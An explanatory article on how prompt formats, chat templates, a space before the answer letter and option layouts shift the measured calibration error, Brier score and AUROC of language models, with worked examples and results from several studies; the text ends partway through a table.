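# How prompt formats and chat templates change the measured calibration of language models

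## What does a calibration figure measure, and what is a prompt format?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special marker. Calibration is the agreement between the model's confidence and how often its answers are correct. Researchers measure it to find out how far people can trust each answer. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on.

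Accuracy does not measure whether a model's confidence tracks its correctness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can treat low confidence as a sign of a likely error. The other model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so its confidence doesn't help users find its errors.

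To measure calibration, researchers give a model questions with known answers. The prompt format is everything in the input except the content of the question: wording, layout, markers, spacing, roles and any standing instructions. For one model on one task, the measured calibration error can change with the template around the question, the speaker who gives the answer, or a single space before the answer letter. Researchers also have no common practice to follow. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Existing figures come largely from separate studies, each with its own format.

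### Expected calibration error

The definition that later studies build on comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

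No finite test can check this condition directly, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins. With ten bins of equal width, the first bin holds confidences up to 0.1, the second those above 0.1 and up to 0.2, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

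$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The term $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.11 is 11 percentage points. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

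A prompt format can change the calibration figure even when the answers stay the same. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. With the first format, it gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 22 are correct. With the second format, it gives the same answers, but the two confidences fall to 0.8 and 0.55.

| Format | Answers | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
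|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 15 points | 9 points |
| First | 40 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.55 | 5 points | 2 points |
| Second | 60 | 0.80 | 45 | 0.75 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Second | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 11 points in the first format and 3 points in the second. The model gets the same 67 questions right both times, so a table of accuracies would show no difference.

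### The Brier score and AUROC

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 0.67. All 100 answers would fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match exactly, so the ECE would be zero.

The Brier score is less open to this. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ for each answer and the outcome $y_i$, scored 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

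$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. In the example, the first format scores 0.226 and the second 0.213. The constant guess of 0.67 scores 0.221, which is better than the first format and worse than the second, even though its ECE is lower than that of either format.

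AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. The example has 67 correct and 33 wrong answers, which form 2,211 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 810 pairs, the wrong answer does in 330, and the two tie in 1,071. That gives an AUROC of 0.61.

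AUROC is 0.61 in both formats. The second format lowered the confidences but kept the 60 answers above the 40, and AUROC depends only on that order, so even halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. ECE does change, because it compares the confidence values themselves with observed frequencies. If a new format changes ECE but not AUROC for a fixed set of answers, it may have shifted only the level of confidence. If AUROC changes too, the format has reordered the answers, an inference that Kim and Kang (2026) draw in their own experiments in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*.

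A confidence estimator can score well on both measures without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. One of their artificial estimators used only the difficulty of the question, so it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. It still reached an ECE of 1 point and an AUROC of 0.83.

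### Which probabilities count, and how many answers

Two studies can both report "ECE" but calculate it from different probabilities. A multiple-choice question with four options yields four probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of spacing in multiple-choice tests, uses only the probability of the option the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use all four and treat each option as a separate prediction, either correct or incorrect. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use only the most likely option for their ECE but plot every option in their calibration charts. They also use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions rather than equal widths.

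ECE can differ a lot depending on whether it counts only the chosen options or all of them. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, giving 0.7 to its chosen option and 0.1 to each of the others, and gets 50 right. If only the chosen options count, confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 20 points. Counting every option adds 300 predictions at 0.1, of which 50, or about 17%, are correct. The gap for those is under 7 points, and they make up three quarters of the total, so the ECE falls to 10 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing them would see an improvement even though the model's answers and probabilities are the same.

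ECE also varies with the sample of questions, and chance tends to push it up. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct answers in a bin will usually land a little above or below the confidence. Because the formula takes absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model with 60 answers at 0.8 confidence and 40 at 0.55, ECE would average about 5 points, so the 3 points in the example's second format are no evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, chance would contribute only about half a point.

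Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They built a perfectly calibrated artificial model, with confidences distributed like those of an image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. Binned ECE with 15 bins was systematically large, although the true error was zero. Binning can also bias the estimate downwards, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel when averaged. With unlimited data, binning can only understate the true error. In small samples of well-calibrated predictions, upward bias is the main concern. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe the standard estimator as biased upwards and propose one without bins that, on average, does not exceed the true error.

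### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of these measures need a confidence value for each answer, and there is more than one place to get it.

Token confidence is a measure of confidence taken from the probability a model assigns to the tokens of an answer. In a multiple-choice test, this is usually the probability of the answer letter, which can be calculated in two ways. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.10 in total, and words that might open a sentence, such as "The", the remaining 0.60. The raw confidence in B is 0.30, but dividing it by the four letters' total of 0.40 gives 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE both ways for five small models on five datasets with five prompt variants each, and the two versions differed by 14.9 points on average.

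For an answer of several tokens, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.36. Since this product shrinks as answers get longer, many studies, including Kim and Kang's, use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 in this example. Both values depend on the scoring context, which is the full text that precedes the answer when the evaluator reads its token confidence.

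Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is confidence that the model writes out as a number or phrase. Kim and Kang ask for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a percentage in one experiment and for one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", in another. They convert the phrases into evenly spaced numbers, so "somewhat high", the fifth phrase, becomes 0.67. The researchers chose this conversion, and the number may not match what the phrase means to a reader. Ordinary users can see stated confidence, which is an advantage. However, software must be able to extract a value from the reply, and replies without one are usually left out of the calculation.

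Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a third measure, P(True). The evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model gives to "true". P(True) comes from the model's probabilities, as token confidence does, but it concerns a judgement about an answer, as stated confidence does, and so does not depend directly on how likely the model was to use those particular words. A model can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another, so a calibration figure means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

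### Base models, aligned models and chat templates

Developers usually build a language model in two stages, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes for Meta's Llama 3. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add a second question, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then train the model further on instructions or human preferences to produce an aligned model, which papers also call an instruction-tuned, post-trained or chat model. Studies disagree about whether this second stage harms calibration, partly because they used different formats.

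Aligned models normally receive their input through a chat template, which uses special tokens to split the input into system, user and assistant turns. The user's turn holds the question and the assistant's turn holds the model's reply. *Chat templates*, a guide from the software company Hugging Face, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. The special tokens differ between models, even between chat models with the same base model. The prompt normally ends with the special token that opens the assistant's turn. If an evaluator leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

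The system turn comes first and holds the system prompt, a set of instructions often partly hidden from the user. In the example on Meta's *Llama 3.1* page, it contains the date the model's training data ends, the current date, and a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

### One question in two formats

The table below shows one question as plain text and in a chat template. Each of the two right-hand columns, read from top to bottom, is a complete input. Words in italics describe special tokens.

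| Part | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Role | | *marker that opens the system turn* |
| System prompt | | You are a helpful assistant. |
| Role | | *markers that close the system turn and open the user's turn* |
| Instruction | Answer the following multiple-choice question. | Answer the following multiple-choice question. |
| Content | Which planet has the shortest year? | Which planet has the shortest year? |
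| Option labels | A. Mars | A. Mars |
| | B. Mercury | B. Mercury |
| | C. Venus | C. Venus |
| | D. Earth | D. Earth |
| Role | | *markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's turn* |
| Answer marker | Answer: | Answer: |
| Space | before the letter, or joined to it | before the letter, or joined to it |

The evaluator then reads the probability that the model gives to each of A, B, C and D as the next token. The planets and the question about them are the only content here; the evaluator chooses everything else, and published studies have chosen differently.

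The instruction can be a command, as here, or a description. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use a similar pair of layouts that also differ in this line, which introduces a multiple-choice question in the plain version and is a command to answer one in the chat version. The option labels can be letters with full stops, letters in parentheses or numbers. The answer marker is the string just before the expected answer, such as "Answer:" or "Guess:". A chat template also requires choosing whether to put the marker at the end of the user's turn or the start of the assistant's.

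The space before the answer letter is the least visible choice. Software that splits text into tokens often treats a letter with a space in front and the same letter without one as unrelated tokens. *Mind the Gap* shows that in Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. An evaluator reads the probability of token 35 if the prompt already includes the space, and of token 423 if it doesn't.

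A chat template introduces roles and a system prompt. An evaluator who asks a model for its confidence in a proposed answer must therefore decide whether to put that answer in the user's turn or the model's. The system prompt may also change without anyone intending it. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines six templates, five of which insert the current date from the computer's clock, so the same question formatted on different days produces different inputs.

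Evaluation software makes some of these choices by default. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, adds no chat template or system prompt unless the evaluator requests them. It also puts one space between the question and the answer, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*. Turning on the chat template removes that space, as the program's *Chat Templates* guide explains. A researcher who runs the same test with the template off and then on therefore also changes the spacing, unless they set it by hand.

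## Why can a format change alter confidence when the question stays the same?

A language model receives the question, the instruction, the markers and the spaces as one sequence of tokens. From the whole sequence the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i(c)$ is the score of token $i$ after the text $c$, then

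$$P(i \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_i(c)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(c)}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Token confidence therefore depends on the whole scoring context, and nothing guarantees equal scores after two texts that a human reader would treat as equivalent.

A model's confidence in the same answer can vary greatly with the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang measured the token confidence of answers that five aligned models had already written, using several scoring contexts. Mean confidence was 14.9% when the answers followed only the bare question and "Answer:", and 73.2% when they followed the prompt that had produced them.

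A format change can alter the scores by sharpening or flattening the distribution over the options, adding a bias toward one label, or moving probability to tokens that are not answers. These effects can occur alone or together.

### Sharpening and label bias in numbers

Suppose a model gives the options A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so A's probability is 7.39/12.11, or 61%. If a new format doubles every score, A's probability rises to 85% and A remains the answer. If the new format instead adds 1.5 to B's original score, B rises to 56%, A falls to 34%, and the answer changes to B.

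The table applies the same two changes to three questions that start with equal confidence.

| Original scores (A, B, C, D) | Original answer | Every score doubled | 1.5 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | A, 61% | A, 85% | B, 56% |
| 1, 2, 0, 0 | B, 61% | B, 85% | B, 88% |
| 0, 0, 2, 1 | C, 61% | C, 85% | C, 47% |

If a test contains equal numbers of these three kinds of questions and the original probabilities are exactly right, accuracy is 61% and ECE is zero. Doubling the scores doesn't change the answers or the accuracy, but it raises ECE to 24 points. Sharpening can also improve calibration. If the model were right on 85% of these questions, the original format would have an ECE of 24 points and the sharper one would have an ECE of zero.

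The bias toward B also raises ECE to about 25 points, but accuracy falls to 48%. Answers flip to B where B was already a close second, which tends to be where the model had low confidence. ECE alone could not distinguish these two changes. A label bias does not always hurt, since it can offset an existing bias in the opposite direction.

A label bias usually changes AUROC because it makes confidence depend partly on the letter. The model is equally likely to be right on the second and third kinds of question, but its confidence is 88% on one and 47% on the other.

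Sharpening can change AUROC when questions have four options, because it can change how the questions rank by confidence. A question with scores of 2, 1.5, −4 and −4 starts at 62% confidence, just above the 61% of the questions in the table. Doubling the scores raises it only to 73%, while the questions in the table rise to 85%. With two options the ranking stays the same, because the question with the larger gap between its scores always has the higher confidence.

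In Kim and Kang's experiment, AUROC for the same answers rose from 0.57 to 0.76 between the two contexts. The context therefore changed how the answers ranked by confidence, but sharpening of the underlying scores could have contributed to this change.

### Label bias in early few-shot prompts

Researchers documented label bias well before chat templates were common. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues studied GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, using prompts that contained a few solved examples. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, changing only the order of four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

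*Calibrate Before Use* traces the instability of few-shot prompting to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, so when three positive examples preceded one negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. Finally, it favoured words that are common in ordinary text. On a topic-classification task with equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

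Zhao and colleagues measured the combined bias by replacing the review with a content-free input, the string "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% with one prompt that contained two examples. Their correction divides each label's probability by its content-free probability, which ranks the labels the same way as subtracting a label-specific constant from each score. This fits their finding that the biases typically amount to a simple shift in the output. For one prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy.

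"Calibrate Before Use" calls its procedure contextual calibration, using "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale. The goal was to improve accuracy, and the paper reports accuracy gains of up to 30 points, not reductions in ECE.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that using "N/A" in the content-free test can introduce a new bias on tasks with pairs of sentences. If both the question and the candidate sentence read "N/A", the model tends to predict that one follows from the other, probably because the two strings match.

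Label bias persists in aligned models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave Llama 2 70B survey questions with an example of the desired format that ended in "Answer: C". C then had the highest first-token probability among the options about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they instructed the model to start with a single letter. Changing the example to "Answer: A/B/C" shifted the choices toward A and B. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found that GPT-4o mini often favours the first of two options in a prompt and Llama 3.1 8B the second, whatever the numbers in the text imply.

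### Probability on tokens that are not answers

The worked example included only the four letters. Suppose that, under a different format, the model also gives a score of 3 to "The", which could begin a full-sentence answer. A's probability falls from 61% to 23%, although the letters' scores have not changed. Dividing A's probability by the four letters' total probability restores 61%, but this is useful only if the letters' relative probabilities still reflect the model's answer.

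Wang, Ma and colleagues tested whether the option with the highest first-token probability matches the answer the model writes out, which they extracted from the reply with a trained classifier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they told six aligned models to give only a single letter. The two answers still disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. On survey questions, the mismatch reached 66.2%. Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals, but refusals explained only part of the mismatch. The study did not measure calibration, but on about half the MMLU questions, a first-token calibration figure for Llama 2 7B would be based on a different answer from the one the user sees.

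A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Llama 2 models always open with a space token, while Gemma 7B usually begins by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading a later token made the results slightly more robust, but the written answers were still more stable. Where the mismatch was small, as with Mistral 7B, the written answer had no advantage. The problem therefore depends on how each model tends to begin its reply.

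A prompt can also cause the scoring method to misread answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason before answering, but their default scoring still read only the first character of the reply. The replies began with words such as "The", "Looking" or "Let", and measured accuracy on a science test averaged 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for the other prompts. When they searched the same replies for the final answer, they recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

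Another remedy is to write the beginning of the model's reply. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started the assistant's turn with a short stem ending in "my answer is:". For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the share of questions on which the most likely token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE that uses adaptive bins, fell from 20.6 to 12.9 points. Accuracy among the four letters also rose, from 63.1% to 68.4%, so the lower error may partly reflect better answers.

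Without the stem, a letter was seldom the most likely token, yet the most likely letter was still correct 63.1% of the time, far more often than a guess would be. The ranking of the options can still be useful even when the model gives them all low probability.

In other cases the ranking is useless. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, built a prompt that quotes a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model must then estimate how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The evaluator reads the probabilities the model assigns to those five numbers. In one test of Qwen3 4B, the model was about to answer the quoted question instead. The most likely token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five numbers together had a median probability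 of about one in a quadrillion. The scoring software still returned a forecast, because it divided each number's probability by the total for all five. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance.

Deleting the quoted instruction, a direct test of the cause, reduced the share of prompts on which a letter was the most likely token from at least 95% to zero on all three Qwen3 models. Adding an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about", raised AUROC to 0.62 and lowered the Brier score from 0.475 to 0.254, still slightly worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

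Guo, Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in the default P(True) estimator of lm-polygraph, an open-source library for measuring model confidence. "True" and "False" had almost no probability at the position the library reads. In this case, dividing each probability by their sum did help, raising AUROC on MMLU from 0.50 to 0.66. A low total probability for the options can reveal a problem without correct answers, but they are needed to tell whether the remaining confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

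### Why aligned models might react differently

One explanation is that some formats are unfamiliar to the model. Developers train aligned models on conversations with a particular turn structure, so a plain-text exam question differs from that training. Chat tokens are similarly unfamiliar to many base models. An unfamiliar input could alter the scores in any of the three ways. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but they have mostly measured accuracy rather than confidence.

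Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, trained a small Llama model on chat-formatted instructions and tested it with and without the chat template. The model scored 39.4% on school mathematics problems with the template and 23.9% without it. On MMLU the two scores were almost equal, at 48.7% and 48.8%, and on a programming test the model did better without the template. Another copy of the model, trained and tested on plain instructions, scored 43.6% on the mathematics problems. This suggests that matching the training and test formats helped on that task, even without chat tokens.

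Yun and colleagues also found that chat templates reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution in existing aligned models, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. This is direct evidence of sharpening. Their explanation, that models learn repeated templates as strong cues for particular kinds of output, is a hypothesis. Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, since the higher confidence may match the model's accuracy.

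Familiarity with a format does not by itself explain the calibration results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. If it did, aligned models should have lower error with the chat template they were trained on, but ECE was higher with the template than in plain text for all six models tested on MMLU. The study did not test base models with a chat template, so it does not show whether an unfamiliar format raises their error.

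Kim and Kang's results suggest that the wording of the instruction can matter more than the turn structure. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's changed the ECE of token confidence by 3.1 points on average, while adding an instruction to give only a short guess changed it by 17.5 points. When they repeated the main comparison with base models, the effect was weaker, with a statistically clear change in ECE in 11 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, against 19 of 20 for aligned models. This is consistent with alignment training making confidence more sensitive to instructions, but it does not show which part of that training is responsible.

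Aligned models may also differ from base models in how much total probability they put on the given options. Lovering and colleagues tested models with sentences such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. On these colour problems, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B put 38% of its probability on the two options together, while the aligned version put 80%. Aligned models also tended to put too much probability on one option. GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7% when the correct probability was 50.2%. However, the aligned models also received an added instruction to follow the numbers, so they differed from the base models in prompt as well as training.

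Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified "entropy neurons" inside the network, which scale all the scores together through a normalisation step. They change confidence with little effect on which token ranks first, much like the doubling in the worked example. Other neurons push the scores toward or away from common tokens, which resembles the common-word bias in GPT-3. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the account of entropy neurons. Disabling three of them changed the output of GPT-2 Medium but had no measurable effect in a version of the model without the normalisation step.

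The idea that a format change acts through these neurons is still conjecture. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' effects on ordinary text, not on the same question in two formats. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and aligned models have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between the models. That comparison does not show whether the same neurons respond differently when the rest of the network or the prompt format changes their inputs.

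## How much do answer markers, spaces and option layout change calibration error?

A space before the answer letter can change ECE by several points, although for most models the change is about one point or less. The most detailed measurements come from *Mind the Gap*, which compared two ways of handling the space after "Answer:". Other studies varied option order, labels, the characters between examples and the output format, but many measured only accuracy.

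### Why one space changes the token

In Llama 3.1, if the prompt ends at the colon, the evaluator reads token 423, which is D with a leading space. If the prompt also includes the space, the space becomes a separate token and the evaluator reads token 35, which is D alone. The finished line looks the same in both cases, but the scoring context and the scored token differ.

The bare letter is a reasonable token to read because it labels the option in the list above, but so is the letter with its space, because the tokenizer normally produces it when it encodes the whole line. Published papers use both, and *Mind the Gap* reports that Lighteval, an evaluation program from Hugging Face, handles the space differently across datasets.

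Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?* why ending a prompt with a space can distort a model's next-token probabilities. Tokenizers usually split text just before a space, so their tokens can begin with a space but rarely end with one. A prompt that ends in a space therefore stops partway through the token that the model would normally predict. In another example of a prompt that ends mid-token, Llama 3.2 1B gave "g" a probability of only 0.002 after "natural language processin", because the model had learned "processing" as a single token.

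Their experiments covered Chinese, German and computer code, not answer letters. In a multiple-choice test, a trailing space might lower the probability of all four letters by the same factor. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four, as *Mind the Gap* does, would remove that effect. ECE would then change only if the space also altered the letters' relative probabilities.

### The effect of the space on 15 models

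*Mind the Gap* tested 15 models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on 14,042 MMLU questions. It calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins. To check whether joining the space to the letter lowered ECE, it used a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in ECE each time. The table starts with the largest reduction in ECE, and asterisks mark statistically significant reductions.

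| Model | ECE, space separate | ECE, space joined | Accuracy, space separate | Accuracy, space joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 12.00 | 4.05* | 23.65% | 24.39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74* | 56.25% | 57.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50* | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.18 | 0.91* | 71.17% | 71.31% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.16 | 1.15* | 37.25% | 38.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.95 | 1.95* | 72.82% | 74.62% |
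| Mistral 7B | 1.40 | 0.51* | 60.17% | 60.28% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.83 | 11.98* | 59.70% | 60.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.19 | 3.77* | 67.28% | 68.73% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.10 | 0.72 | 81.93% | 83.24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.47 | 1.16* | 76.16% | 76.64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 77.28% | 77.66% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 | 57.43% | 57.77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.88 | 3.05 | 69.38% | 70.99% |
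| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 | 82.31% | 82.60% |

Joining the space to the letter lowered ECE for 12 of the 15 models, significantly for ten. The median change, ignoring direction, was 0.9 points, and only GPT Neo 2.7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B changed by more than two points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of 0.5 to 1 point on a test of this size, so small differences between the best-calibrated models mean little.

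Accuracy rose for every model, which may explain part of the drop in ECE. It cannot explain much of the drop for Gemma 3 12B or Mistral 7B, whose accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points while their ECE fell by 1.3 and 0.9 points. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose by 1.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.7. If the model was overconfident throughout, the accuracy gain would account for about 1.7 points of that fall, and lower confidence for the rest.

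GPT Neo's confidence changed even though its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. With four options, the chosen one has a probability of at least 25%, so a guessing model's ECE is roughly its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The ECE figures therefore imply that GPT Neo's mean confidence fell from about 36% to 28%.

The three exceptions are Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For the first two, ECE rose by less than 0.2 points. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it rose by almost a point on MMLU, but it fell on four of the five other datasets and stayed the same on the fifth. On ARC Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, it fell from 2.0 to 0.3 points. Llama's exception therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and test.

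Those five datasets each contain 500 to 10,003 questions. Joining the space reduced ECE in most cases. For Gemma 3 4B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ECE fell from 15.0 to 10.1 points. For Llama 2 7B on ARC Easy, the easier science set, ECE rose from 7.9 to 9.0 points even though accuracy improved from 57.6% to 61.5%. This can happen when a model is underconfident, because higher accuracy then widens the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

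ECE can also change little when confidence changes a lot. On one dataset, joining the space raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B from 63.3% to 75.0%, while ECE fell only from 3.2 to 1.9 points. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so mean confidence must have risen by at least 6.6 points.

### Labels, option order and the position of the question

*Mind the Gap* repeated the comparison with other layouts, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

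| Layout | Accuracy, space separate | Accuracy, space joined | ECE, space separate | ECE, space joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.07% | 64.18% | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.21% | 62.21% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Space before each label in the list | 61.89% | 63.25% | 1.86 | 0.74 |
| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% | 6.82 | 2.74 |
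| Five shuffled option orders, average | 61.53% | 63.37% | 2.98 | 0.56 |

The numeric labels serve as a control. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a digit from the space before it, so both versions of the prompt end in the same tokens and give identical results.

Whether a label style raises or lowers ECE depends on the spacing. Parentheses lower ECE from 2.58 to 1.92 points when the space is separate, but raise it from 0.50 to 1.07 when the space is joined. Numbers also give a lower ECE than letters when the space is separate and a higher one when it is joined.

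The layout with a space before each label tests whether matching tokens helps, because the joined letter is also the token in the option list. If matching helped, the joined version should have improved, but its accuracy fell slightly and its ECE rose by 0.24 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

Most of these layouts change accuracy by less than one point for a given spacing, so they mainly change confidence. Putting the options before the question, however, lowers accuracy by about 16 points and raises ECE by 4.2 points with a separate space and 2.2 with a joined one. ECE rises much less than accuracy falls because the model also becomes less confident. With a separate space, the figures imply that mean confidence dropped by at least 7 points.

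*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply when a reading passage came after the question and options instead of before them. Unfamiliarity with the order does not seem to be the main cause, because the drop was nearly the same in base and aligned versions of nine models, and five solved examples in the new order raised accuracy by only 3.1%. The comparison does not estimate the effect on calibration.

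The choice of symbol can also matter. *ABCD* (2026) gave every option the same label, such as a dash or an "X", and suggests that an "X" can bias the results because people often use it to mark wrong answers. This test did not measure calibration either.

### Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning

*Mind the Gap* also added five solved examples to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. With the space joined, accuracy rose from 63.93% to 65.78% and ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.37 points. Joining the space still gave better accuracy and calibration than separating it, even though the examples showed the model which form to use.

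Asking the model to reason before answering had a larger effect. It raised accuracy to about 70% with either spacing, but it also raised ECE well above the figures without reasoning, to 6.36 points with the space separate and 3.75 with it joined. This may be because the model often settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is almost certain of the letter even when the reasoning is wrong. Joining the space still reduced ECE significantly, but the difference in accuracy was no longer significant.

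Reasoning can also lower calibration error. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models to judge whether one variable directly causes another. Reasoning lowered the ECE of stated confidence for a small Gemma 4 model on three datasets. AUROC did not consistently improve, so the model's confidence came closer to its overall accuracy but did not reliably get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No single prompt style gave the best calibration across all models and datasets.

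### Option order within a single question

Shuffling the options hardly changed the overall ECE of Llama 3.1 8B. Across the original order and five random ones, ECE ranged from 2.51 to 3.32 points with the space separate and from 0.41 to 0.64 points with the space joined. The model's confidence on individual questions could still change with the order, even though the overall ECE was stable.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each in eight option orders. The smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of the questions, and the larger on 55%. They then averaged each option's probability over four orders in which every option appeared once in each position.

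| Model | Method | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
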